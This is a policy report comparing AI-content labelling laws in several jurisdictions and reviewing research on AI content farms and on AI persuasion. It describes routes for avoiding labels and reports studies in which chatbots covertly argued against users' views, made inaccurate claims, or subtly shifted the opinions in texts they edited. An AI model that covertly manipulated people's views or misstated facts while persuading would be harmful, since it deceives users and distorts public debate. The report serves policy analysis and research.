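Such laws may be easier to defend in court because they require a company to state facts about its own product. Musk's company xAI challenged another California law, which makes AI companies disclose information about their training data, but a federal judge refused to block it. California has asked the appeal court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute (2026), a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting the state, which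 suggests that some free speech advocates see such duties very differently from a notice on a parody. The case is only indirect evidence about the AI Transparency Act, because a mark inside a user's picture is closer to the user's own speech than a list of training data is.

The federal government may try to override such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including those that might violate the First Amendment by compelling AI developers or deployers to disclose information. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress. Public Citizen, a consumer group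 that campaigns for deepfake laws, has urged Congress not to override the states.

### China requires labels from everybody

China's labelling measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with three other authorities, have applied since 1 September 2025. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and place duties on three groups:

- **AI services** must add a visible or audible label to content that could confuse the public, such as chatbot text and cloned voices. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the service.
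- **Platforms** must check uploads for hidden labels and tell users whether a post is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected to be AI-made.
- **Users** who post AI-made content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function.

The measures contain no exemption for news, art, satire or personal use. An article still needs its label even if an editor has checked it line by line. The closest thing to an exception is Article 9, which lets a user ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label. The service must first make the user accept responsibility for labelling the copy, and must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

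That record probably does the most harm to free expression. The label alone would be a small burden on a satirist, but Chinese online services must verify their users' identities, so the authorities could trace an unlabelled caricature of an official to the person who made it. The EU's hidden marks, by contrast, are not meant to identify the creator. Platforms can also harm free expression by labelling a genuine recording, for example of a protest, as suspected AI content.

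The lack of a press exemption in China's labelling rules matters less than it would elsewhere, because the state already decides through licences who may publish news online. Earlier rules ban using synthetic media for fake news and allow reposts of AI-made news only from officially approved sources.

### South Korea puts the duty on AI businesses

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Under Article 31, a business that provides a generative AI product must tell users beforehand that it runs on AI and must indicate that its output is AI-made. If the output is sound, images or video that people would struggle to tell from reality, users must be able to clearly recognise the notice. For artistic or creative work, the business may give this notice in a way that doesn't interfere with showing or enjoying the work. This allowance closely resembles the EU's rule.

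The Act does not mention journalism or satire, but an exemption for them is less necessary because its duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer products built on it. The government's guidance treats someone who only uses a tool to make content, such as a film studio or a YouTuber, as a user without a labelling duty. The same applies to a newspaper or propaganda site that publishes a chatbot's article.

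This restricts free expression very little. The maximum fine is 30 million won (under €20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A user can remove a label and publish the result without breaking the Act, which is an obvious weakness.

South Korea's election law is much stricter with users. Since January 2024 it has banned everyone from campaigning with realistic deep fakes in the 90 days before an election, even with a label, with a penalty of up to seven years in prison. Before that period, a deep fake used for campaigning needs a label. There is no exemption for satire, so whether the law covers a comedian's deep fake sketch depends on whether officials regard it as campaigning. News reports are safer, since reporting on a deep fake is not normally campaigning.

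### India makes platforms check what users declare

India amended its Information Technology Rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. They apply to "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images or video that seem real and that people are likely to mistake for an actual person or event. The definition excludes text. It also excludes routine editing, translation and the good-faith preparation of documents or teaching materials, provided they do not mislead.

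In India, companies that offer tools for making synthetic content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. Social media companies with at least five million registered users in the country must ask users whether a post is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic posts. A company that knowingly lets violations through can lose its legal protection against liability for users' posts.

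India's rules have no exemption for news, art or satire. After objections, the government sensibly dropped a draft requirement for labels to cover at least 10% of an image. But the final rules require AI tools to block some content altogether, including fakes that misrepresent what a person said or did in a way likely to deceive. A convincing parody of a minister could fit that description, in which case labelling it might not be enough.

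The amendment also gives platforms three hours, down from 36, to obey a removal order from a court or the government. That is too short for a platform to seriously consider whether a video is satire, and a platform that refuses an order risks losing its legal protection. The shorter deadline probably threatens Indian satirists more than the labels do. Courts have sometimes restrained the government. In 2024, after a challenge by the comedian Kunal Kamra, the Bombay High Court struck down a plan for an official unit to identify false news about the government. But in 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to the portal through which officials send removal requests.

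### One unchecked article under each set of rules

Suppose a website publishes an AI-written article about pension reform that nobody has checked. In the EU, the site must label it. In China, the chatbot's output should already carry a label, which the site must not remove. In South Korea, the chatbot's maker must indicate that the text is AI-made, but the site has no duty to pass this on to readers. India's rules, California's AI Transparency Act and most US state election laws don't apply because the article is text.

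| Rule | Who must label | Exemptions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical US state election law | People who distribute deep fakes of candidates near an election | News reports, platforms and evident satire, often with conditions | Courts, after a complaint or prosecution |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Large AI companies | Text; services offering only their own films, television or games | Courts, in cases brought by government lawyers |
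| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users who post | None for news, art or satire | Platforms, then the authorities |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that provide AI products | Lighter notice for art; people who only use AI tools have no duty | The science ministry |
| India's IT Rules | AI tools and large platforms, with declarations from users | Text and routine editing; none for news, art or satire | Platforms, under orders from courts or the government |

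## Can AI-run persuasion campaigns avoid the label legally?

In the EU, a website that publishes unchecked AI articles about politics has to label them. Thousands of sites publish such articles without a label, and governments or political operators run some of these sites. Whether these campaigns use an exemption or break the law depends on who runs them, where they are and whether anybody reads the articles before publication.

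### What the known operations do

By March 2026, NewsGuard had counted 3,006 AI content farms publishing in 16 languages. If the number kept growing by 300 to 500 a month, it would now be roughly 5,600 to 7,400. Another count, reported in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), is much higher, at more than 15,000 sites in French alone.

The gap probably has a lot to do with NewsGuard's strict definition. NewsGuard lists a site only if AI produces a substantial part of its content, there is strong evidence that it publishes without significant human oversight, readers could take it for the work of human journalists, and it does not clearly disclose its use of AI, according to Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*. The evidence of missing oversight may be a chatbot's error message left in an article.

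Every site on the list is therefore unlabelled, so the list cannot show what share of AI news sites label their articles. A site that publishes without human oversight also fails the EU's test for the editorial exemption. Since 2 August, any of these sites that publishes public-interest text for EU readers has been breaking the AI Act.

Many content farms exist to earn advertising revenue. Flynn and Fischer (2026) report in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* that monthly ad requests to low-quality AI pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September. A page sends an ad request when it needs an advertisement to show a visitor, so ad requests roughly track traffic, though some of that traffic comes from bots. "GEO" in the title is the practice of writing pages so that chatbots will cite them.

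NewsGuard links 358 of the listed sites, about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose websites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, had documented 77 Storm-1516 campaigns by March 2025. A typical campaign starts with a staged video or a forged document. A fake news site reports it, and influencers, some paid, spread the story.

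The security company Recorded Future uses the name CopyCop for a network closely tied to Storm-1516. It believes that John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow, runs the network. In September 2025 the company reported that CopyCop had set up more than 300 websites that year, which posed as local media, political parties and fact-checkers. The network uses AI to rewrite other outlets' articles with a political slant. In 2024, some of its articles still contained the instructions given to the model, including one to take a conservative line against the French government. CopyCop originally used OpenAI's technology, but by 2025 it was running modified versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 on its own servers, where no AI company can cut off its access or watermark its output.

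The Pravda network is the largest by volume and makes the least use of generative AI. Its software copies and translates material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that some 150 Pravda sites had published 3.6 million articles in the previous year, or nearly 10,000 a day. Because people wrote the originals, readers could learn from an AI label only that a machine had translated them.

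Very few people visit the Pravda sites. According to the same NewsGuard report, the main English-language site had an average of 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the website of the Russian state broadcaster RT. The fake newspapers in Storm-1516 also matter mainly because influencers can link to them. NewsGuard counted about 55 million views of social media posts spreading five false stories about France between December 2024 and March 2025. One person can account for several views, and a view isn't evidence that anybody believed the story. But most people saw a post about the story rather than the fake newspaper's page, so a label on that page would have reached only a small part of the audience.

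The same thing can happen without a covert network. An AI content farm called CitizenWatchReport falsely claimed that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. NewsGuard found that Russian state media picked up the story, and that it then spread to large American social media accounts.

Chatbots are another way for an unread site to reach people. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT picked up sites of unknown origin that posed as local news in key races for the US House of Representatives, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In NewsGuard's 2025 tests, ten chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network a third of the time. Academic researchers ran a similar test for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* and found such claims in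 only 5% of answers, mostly on subjects with few better sources. NewsGuard asked about specific false stories, sometimes with leading questions, so its figure is closer to a worst case.

Other operations steal the name of a real outlet. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian use of this tactic rose 850% in a year, although that figure doesn't show how many people saw the fakes. These operators are already infringing trademarks and committing fraud, so an exemption from a labelling rule doesn't help them.

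### One editor and 500 articles a day

The editorial exemption matters more to people who operate openly. Suppose a company in an EU country runs 40 news-style websites. A language model writes 500 articles a day for them, about a dozen per site, which would not look unusual for a small newsroom. The company gives its real name and address on every site and employs one editor.

In an eight-hour day, the editor has 57.6 seconds for each article. If the articles average 400 words, just reading them at a normal speed would take about 14 hours. Fact-checking each one for ten minutes would take about 83 hours, the daily work of more than ten editors.

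| Question | Answer under the AI Act | What an authority could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Is the company a deployer? | Yes | Easy for one site, harder to show that the same company runs all 40 |
| Did AI write the articles? | Yes | A watermark may show it, if the model adds one. Detection software gives only a probability |
| Are they public-interest text? | Politics and health are, recipes and most match reports are not | Clear from the articles |
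| Did a competent person review the substance? | Not for most of them | Only indirectly, from the numbers, uncorrected errors or staff |
| Does someone hold editorial responsibility? | Yes, the company | Clear from the site |

The company therefore has to label nearly all its articles on matters of public interest. The exemption applies to each text separately, so the editor could properly check 48 articles a day and publish those without a label. If only 300 of the 500 articles are about matters of public interest, the other 200 need neither a review nor a label.

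Proving a violation is harder. The publication times are public and are strong evidence that the editor did not check most of the articles, but they don't show which ones. An authority would do better to start with an article that contains an invented quotation or a leftover chatbot message, and ask who reviewed it and how.

The company could answer that freelancers did the checking, that people wrote the article in question, or that the model supplied a source for every claim and the editor only had to click the links. The authority can ask for invoices and system logs, but neither the Act nor the code of practice requires the company to have kept a record of each review. An honest company would usually have some trace of ten people's work, such as payments to them. If there is none, an authority could reasonably conclude that the reviews never happened.

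Something similar happened when Brown Brothers Media bought struggling news sites and turned them into what the technology site Futurism calls AI-powered content mills. For *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media*, Harrison Dupré (2026) had to piece together which sites belonged to the company, and an authority would have to do the same. Twelve days later, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported that the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, after Futurism's investigation. An old local title is worth buying for this purpose because readers already trust the name.

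The company in the example could also legally avoid the label by hiring enough editors. Eleven editors at €45,000 each would cost about €500,000 a year. This is probably too much for a site that relies on cheap advertising, but a political party, a large company or a wealthy donor could afford it. If the model's sources are good enough for an editor to check an article properly in three minutes, three or four editors are enough.

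The editors would have to remove false statements, but the exemption doesn't require the articles to be fair. One organisation could legally use one model to publish 500 accurate articles a day across 40 sites without a label, all about crimes committed by immigrants or all about the failures of one party. Readers would have no reason to suspect that the articles came from the same source. This is the most important gap that the editorial exemption creates.

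A newspaper with a strong political line may do the same, and lawmakers should not try to stop it. But until recently, publishing 500 articles a day required dozens of reporters, who cost money and sometimes objected to what they were told to write. The exemption applies as though those limits still existed.

### Personal accounts

The exclusion for personal use allows real supporters who run a campaign in their spare time to post unlabelled deep fakes legally, as long as no party or company directs them. Outsiders cannot tell these supporters from organised posters.

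Before Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026, NewsGuard identified 34 TikTok accounts that posted AI content attacking Péter Magyar, the main challenger to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. The labelling rules did not yet apply. Today, realistic videos from such accounts would need a label if an organisation ran the accounts, but not if 34 private citizens did. An authority would need the platform's account data or payment records to find out who ran them.

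The personal exclusion also doesn't cover someone who regularly earns advertising revenue from a channel, because they are acting professionally. *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) describes channels that attract huge audiences with invented stories about the collapse of states governed by Democrats. People who regularly earn advertising revenue from such channels have to label realistic scenes of events that never happened if they are in the EU or foresee an audience there. An editor's approval would not exempt them, because the editorial exemption doesn't cover video.

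The personal exclusion also covers only deployers, so the software's provider still has duties. The European Commission lists AI bots on social networks among the systems whose providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. If a supporter lets a bot argue with strangers, its provider must have designed it to disclose that it is AI. A hobbyist who builds a bot and releases it under their own name may have a provider's duties too, but few hobbyists will know this, and an authority would struggle to find them.

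Personal accounts are therefore a real exemption for individuals and an enforcement problem when organisations hide behind them.

### Calling it satire

Claiming satire does little to help a campaign avoid the label in the EU, because satire still requires a notice, and the lighter form is available only when the audience can plainly see that the content is satirical. A staged confession by a supposed whistleblower would need the ordinary label, even if the account's profile says "parody".

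A campaign could post a video with a discreet notice on its own website, where it is obviously a joke, and rely on others to copy it without the notice. The campaign would be responsible if it planned this, because it would have foreseen the wider audience, but the plan would be difficult to prove.

### Publishers outside the EU

The labelling duty normally covers foreign websites too, though it is harder to enforce against them. An authority can write to a site in Moscow, but it can't inspect the site's offices or collect a fine.

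Kovalchuk argues that the Act can constrain foreign states only indirectly, through the commercial platforms, AI tools and distribution channels they use. The Act has almost no practical effect on an operator who runs a modified open-weight model on private servers, as CopyCop already does.

Sanctions are a better tool here. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that it said had used AI to supply a network of at least 100 fake news sites and had built its own AI server to avoid foreign hosting companies. The EU sanctioned Dougan in December 2025. Sanctions don't take the websites down, but they bar European companies from doing business with the people behind them, and nobody has to prove that an editor failed to read an article.

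### Platforms that only host

A social network that carries someone else's unlabelled deep fake does not break the AI Act, though the Digital Services Act may lead the largest platforms to label realistic fakes themselves. The EU's 2024 election guidelines recommend that they do.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested how well this works on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They collected 10,722 public image and video posts by searching for keywords about AI and systemic risks. Experts examined 500 of the posts using the Commission's definition of a deep fake. The researchers also made images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to all four platforms.

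The main results were:

- Only 33% of the deep fakes that the experts identified in systemic-risk contexts carried a label applied by the platform. These deep fakes had a median of 160,000 views.
- Platforms labelled 61% of the researchers' own uploads, although the files contained standard signals that AI had made them.
- The platforms commonly removed those signals after the upload.

The upload result is more damaging to the platforms. Deciding whether a clip found online is a deep fake takes judgement, but the uploaded files already contained signals that identified them, and platforms still missed 39% of them. Platforms also remove these signals, which makes it harder for journalists and researchers to check a file later.

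The 33% figure leaves out labels that creators added themselves. The experts also counted realistic fakes made with ordinary editing software or game footage, as the Digital Services Act does, and an AI detector may miss these. The researchers searched for risky topics, so the figure does not describe social media as a whole. It also doesn't measure how many people broke the law, since some posters were probably private individuals with no duty to label anything.

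Labelling has probably improved. In a June 2025 audit summarised by Rijsbosch and colleagues, AI Forensics found labels on only about half of the AI content on TikTok and under a quarter on Instagram, and creators had added most of those labels. A follow-up two months later found that TikTok itself had labelled 1% of posts from automated AI accounts. In another upload test, published by Indicator in 2026, YouTube labelled about half of the files, TikTok about a third and Instagram 14%. The audits used different samples and definitions, so the exact size of the improvement is unknown. But all four platforms in the latest audit now apply labels automatically.

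A platform that leaves a deep fake unlabelled may face no direct consequence. The Digital Services Act only requires the platform's overall measures against systemic risks to be reasonable, proportionate and effective. Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite legal scholars who think a user's breach of the AI Act's labelling duty is unlikely to oblige a platform to remove the post.

The audit examined images and video, not text. The labelling measure in the Digital Services Act doesn't cover text either, so when someone shares an article from one of the 40 sites, the platform has no specific reason to check whether AI wrote it.

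### Private conversations with a chatbot

A campaign could also use a chatbot to persuade voters one at a time. Private written messages need no label, but the chatbot's provider must notify people that they are talking to AI. A campaign that builds a chatbot and releases it under its own name is the provider, so it must give this notice.

The European Commission is fairly strict about this notice:

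- It must come at the start of the conversation at the latest, and a line in the terms of use does not count.
- Calling the chatbot an "assistant" is too vague.
- The chatbot must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks.
- The provider may leave the notice out when the use of AI is obvious, but only if an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt.

The Commission also says that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing to people, must disclose on whose behalf they act. This would be very useful to voters, since a chatbot may disclose that it is an AI without disclosing that a party is paying for it. The Act only requires the provider to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, so a campaign could challenge the Commission's addition in court, and might win.

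The rule has an exception similar to the one for reviewed articles. No notice is needed if people have properly reviewed the AI's replies and sent them as the main participants in the conversation. A campaign worker can therefore let a chatbot draft hundreds of messages to voters, read each one and send it under her own name without a notice. The Commission says the mere possibility of human intervention is not enough, but nobody outside the campaign can see whether she read a message or only clicked "send". This gap does not involve journalism, but the exception for reviewed articles has the same problem.

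Article 5 of the AI Act bans chatbots that manipulate people in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause them significant harm, even if users are told they are talking to AI. Ordinary political persuasion would rarely meet that standard.

The notice also doesn't help people judge the chatbot's sources. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a candidate knows that a machine is answering, but not that one of its sources is a fake local newspaper. Article 50 doesn't require a chatbot to pass on a label from a page it cites, so a chatbot could repeat a site's articles without the label even if the site obeys the law.

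### Tools that rewrite people's own posts

Many people ask AI to improve their writing, and the tool may slightly change their opinion in the process. This is the hardest route to classify, and it requires no false identity.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models from five families human-written texts on 13 contested topics and told them to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Every model shifted the opinions expressed in the texts in a consistent direction on at least some topics, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The main analysis counted only texts that stayed on the same side of the argument, because a user would probably notice a complete reversal.

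A small shift can grow as people read each other's edited posts. In the researchers' model, the tool turns an opinion *x* into *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, where *ν* is the opinion the tool pulls towards and *m* is the share of the writer's own opinion that survives. People then form a new opinion by combining their original view, weighted by *λ*, with the edited posts they read.

Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5, the tool pulls towards 0.8 and *m* is 0.9. One edit moves a post from 0.5 to 0.53. If people give their original view a weight of 0.2, their opinions settle where

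*x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.08),

which gives about 0.59. The final shift is nearly three times as large as the shift from a single edit. These numbers are only an illustration, and they assume that everybody uses the same tool. The real effect would be smaller if few people did, or if different tools pulled in different directions.

The company that runs the tool can influence which way it leans. Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which the chatbot Grok adds context to other people's posts. On abortion, Grok's context agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts. The researchers traced this to one guideline in X's published instructions for the feature. They did not show that X intended the effect, but a company could produce one like it deliberately by adding a sentence to its instructions.

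The AI Act's marking duty depends on whether a tool changes a text substantially or only polishes it. A shift from 0.5 to 0.53 is very hard to classify either way because it is visible only as an average over hundreds of posts. Each user would probably say the new version still expressed their view.

Readers are unlikely to see a label in any case. Private users don't have to add one, and a knowledgeable professional can usually avoid labeling a post by checking it and taking responsibility for it. The largest platforms might have to treat a biased tool as a systemic risk to public debate, but someone would first have to discover the bias.

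LinkedIn offered a post-improvement tool for more than two years before discontinuing it in 2026. Its users presumably wanted better posts, and readers would have learned very little from a label on each post about which way the tool was biased. Independent testing of such tools would be more useful here than a label.

### Which gaps come from the editorial exemption?

| Route | Position under Article 50 | Result of the editorial exemption? | Other rules that may apply |
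|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, accurate but one-sided articles | Exempt | Yes | Political advertising rules, if somebody pays for the article |
| Articles falsely described as reviewed | Illegal, hard to prove | Yes | Defamation law, if they harm someone's reputation |
| Private people's own posts | Exempt | No | Digital Services Act, for realistic fakes on the largest platforms |
| Fakes presented as satire | Label required, lighter if the satire is evident | No | Defamation and image rights |
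| Publishers outside the EU | Label required, hard to enforce | No | Sanctions |
| Platforms that only host | Exempt | No | Digital Services Act, for the largest |
| One-to-one chatbots | Notice required, unless a person reviews and sends the messages | No | Ban on harmful manipulation |
| Rewriting tools | Marking required only for substantial changes | Rarely | Digital Services Act, for the largest platforms |

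Most ways to avoid the label would remain even if lawmakers abolished the editorial exemption. A private person could still post a fake video without a label, and a site in Moscow could still ignore a Belgian authority. The exemption matters for text that an identifiable organisation publishes, where it creates a legal way to avoid the label and gives rule-breakers a convenient excuse.

Covert state-backed operations don't need the exemption, because they are willing to break the labelling rules. Storm-1516 invents newspapers and forges documents, so its operators would hardly hesitate to omit an AI label. Its sites were unlabelled before the rules applied, and there is no reason to expect that to change. The exemption therefore doesn't matter in the case of state-backed operations, and a stricter review requirement would make no difference to them.

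Operators with something to lose, such as a public relations firm, a political party or a publisher with advertising contracts in the EU, can't disappear when an authority writes to them, and their lawyers will ask what they may legally do. The exemption allows them to publish any amount of AI-written persuasion without a label, provided that they pay enough people to check the facts. Whether the checking is worth the cost depends on how much less persuasive a label would make the articles.

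## Does an AI label change how persuasive a message is?

Labels seem to change the persuasiveness of written arguments very little. In the main experiments, people who noticed and believed the label changed their minds about as much as people who saw no label. Omitting a label harms readers only as much as including it would have helped them, so this finding limits the harm the editorial exemption can do.

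### How far AI can move opinions

In the largest of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a set position in a chat of about nine minutes, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points more than a control group.

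Articles aren't interactive, so a side test in which some participants only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 is more relevant to the editorial exemption. Chatting was 41% more persuasive than reading for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. The difference was about three points in each case, which implies that the text alone shifted attitudes by roughly seven points. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) also found that written messages shift attitudes, even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons.

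Before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the chats raised support for the favoured candidate by two to three points out of 100. A similar test on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs produced larger shifts, of more than ten points. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* adds that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements. Nature Asia notes that these participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the chatbots had an effect even on people who had been told more than an AI label would tell them.

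Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 295 human persuaders, including professional canvassers and four world champion debaters. The AI was more persuasive than every group, even after debaters had practised against it. Its advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, at about 55 words every 92 seconds.

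The effects fade over time. In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of chatting with GPT-4o remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained. In the 2026 study, which followed up after five to ten months, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

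### Persuasive and inaccurate

The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims and got a larger share of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points. It made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

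False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. David Rand, an author of both 2025 papers, made the same point to Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. But people don't notice the errors. In the 2026 experiments, whether people felt that a persuader had lied to them was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

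An editor's review can make an article more accurate without making it much less persuasive, because a long list of true claims for one side of an argument can be very persuasive.

### The same technique outside a survey

Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a setting closer to ordinary life. They built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 registered voters from three US states used for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

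After eight weeks, one group's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single open conversation about basic income moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that these shifts were equivalent to one and 21 percentage points, respectively, in votes on a ballot proposal.

The main obstacle was raising the subject. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to steer conversations that way. Articles don't have quite the same problem because their readers have already chosen the subject, though publishers still have to attract those readers.

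### Labels on written arguments

The best test of a label on text is *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

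The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label did not reduce this effect, as labelled messages were 0.11 points more persuasive than unlabelled ones. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so they hadn't overlooked it.

The experiment could have missed a small effect from the label. Within its margin of error, a label could reduce the message's influence by up to 1.7 points, or a little under a fifth. If that influence faded as quickly as it did in the British chats, the label's effect after a month would be about 0.7 points per reader. That might matter in a very close election, but only if a great many people read the article.

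The researchers also corrected factual errors in the messages by hand before the experiment. Because AI wrote the messages and a person checked the facts, they were very similar to the texts that the EU exempts. The biggest difference is the label, since "expert AI model" sounds more flattering than "AI-generated". A plainer label might have a slightly larger effect.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used the EU's own label, in the week before Article 50 began to apply. They had 1,500 British adults chat with a persuasive chatbot, and varied only what people learned about it:

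| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| The EU's "AI generated" label, before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions to change their opinion | 6.3 points |

Almost everybody in the second group remembered the label. It probably failed because they already knew they were talking to a chatbot, as did 98% to 99% of participants in every group. Readers of an article are less sure who wrote it. In the American experiment, 39% of the unlabelled group thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest didn't know. Telling people which it was still made no difference to how persuasive they found the message.

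The third row is more encouraging, since people seem to discount a message when they learn what its sender wants, but not when they learn which tool wrote it. The notice was unusually blunt, however. It quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its purpose, and the experiment can't show which part of the notice worked. Other research supports the general idea. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that chatbots are less persuasive when people see them as politically biased, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit from briefly teaching people about AI.

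An AI label on each article from the company with 40 websites would not reveal the company's aim or its other 39 sites, which are the facts most likely to make readers sceptical.

Some studies have found that labels weaken a message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. But the experiment measured people's opinion of the arguments, which doesn't always match the arguments' effect on their views.

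A review of health research, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, reports that an AI label weakened messages correcting false health claims, though strong arguments partly offset this. If that result holds, it is an argument against labelling such texts, because the label would make a health agency's corrections less persuasive and would not affect operators who ignore the law.

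### Labels on pictures work better

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-made images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. One post suggested that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. People who saw any kind of warning label believed the posts less, by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

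The label's wording made some difference. In the first experiment, labeling an image only as AI-generated reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, about half as much as labeling it as manipulated. In the second, labeling an image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The plain AI label had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post.

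These effects are modest, and the researchers measured them only a few minutes after people saw the post. Still, they fit the EU's decision to exempt reviewed text but not reviewed deep fakes, since experiments suggest that labels have the least effect on text.

### What a label costs an honest publisher

A label can hurt a publisher's reputation without making the message less persuasive. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had people read short articles from a fictional news outlet. GPT-4o had adapted all of them from real news stories. Some readers saw a one-line notice saying AI was used, and others saw a detailed notice that also said a person had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

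| | No notice | One line | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Asked to see an article's source | 31% | 42% | 46% |

The detailed notice had the most negative effect, even though its assurance about human review should have comforted readers. The experiment was small, with 40 people recruited around a research institute. The researchers excluded six of them for missing a notice, even though they had told everyone to read it. Everyone read the articles without a notice first, so tiredness or familiarity may explain some of the differences between those results and the other two columns.

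Larger experiments have also found that people distrust content labelled as AI-generated. Prajod and colleagues and Wittenberg and colleagues both describe research in which people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, whether or not the headlines were true, and assumed that AI had produced the whole story without supervision. In another study, readers trusted labelled articles less even though they considered them accurate and fair, but listing an article's sources reduced this loss of trust.

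Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a description of a campaign contacting voters. People found the contact less acceptable and thought worse of the organisation behind it when the description said that voters would talk to a chatbot instead of a person. They were judging an imagined conversation, so the reaction to a real one might be milder.

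This penalty falls mostly on publishers with a reputation to protect. A newspaper that labels its articles may lose subscribers, while a content farm whose visitors arrive once from a search engine has none. An operator that illegally omits the label avoids the penalty for labeling.

This is also the best argument for the exemption. Without it, a newspaper that checks every AI-assisted article would have to carry the same notice as a site that checks none, and readers would probably distrust both. But that distrust also gives publishers who don't review their articles a reason to say that they do.

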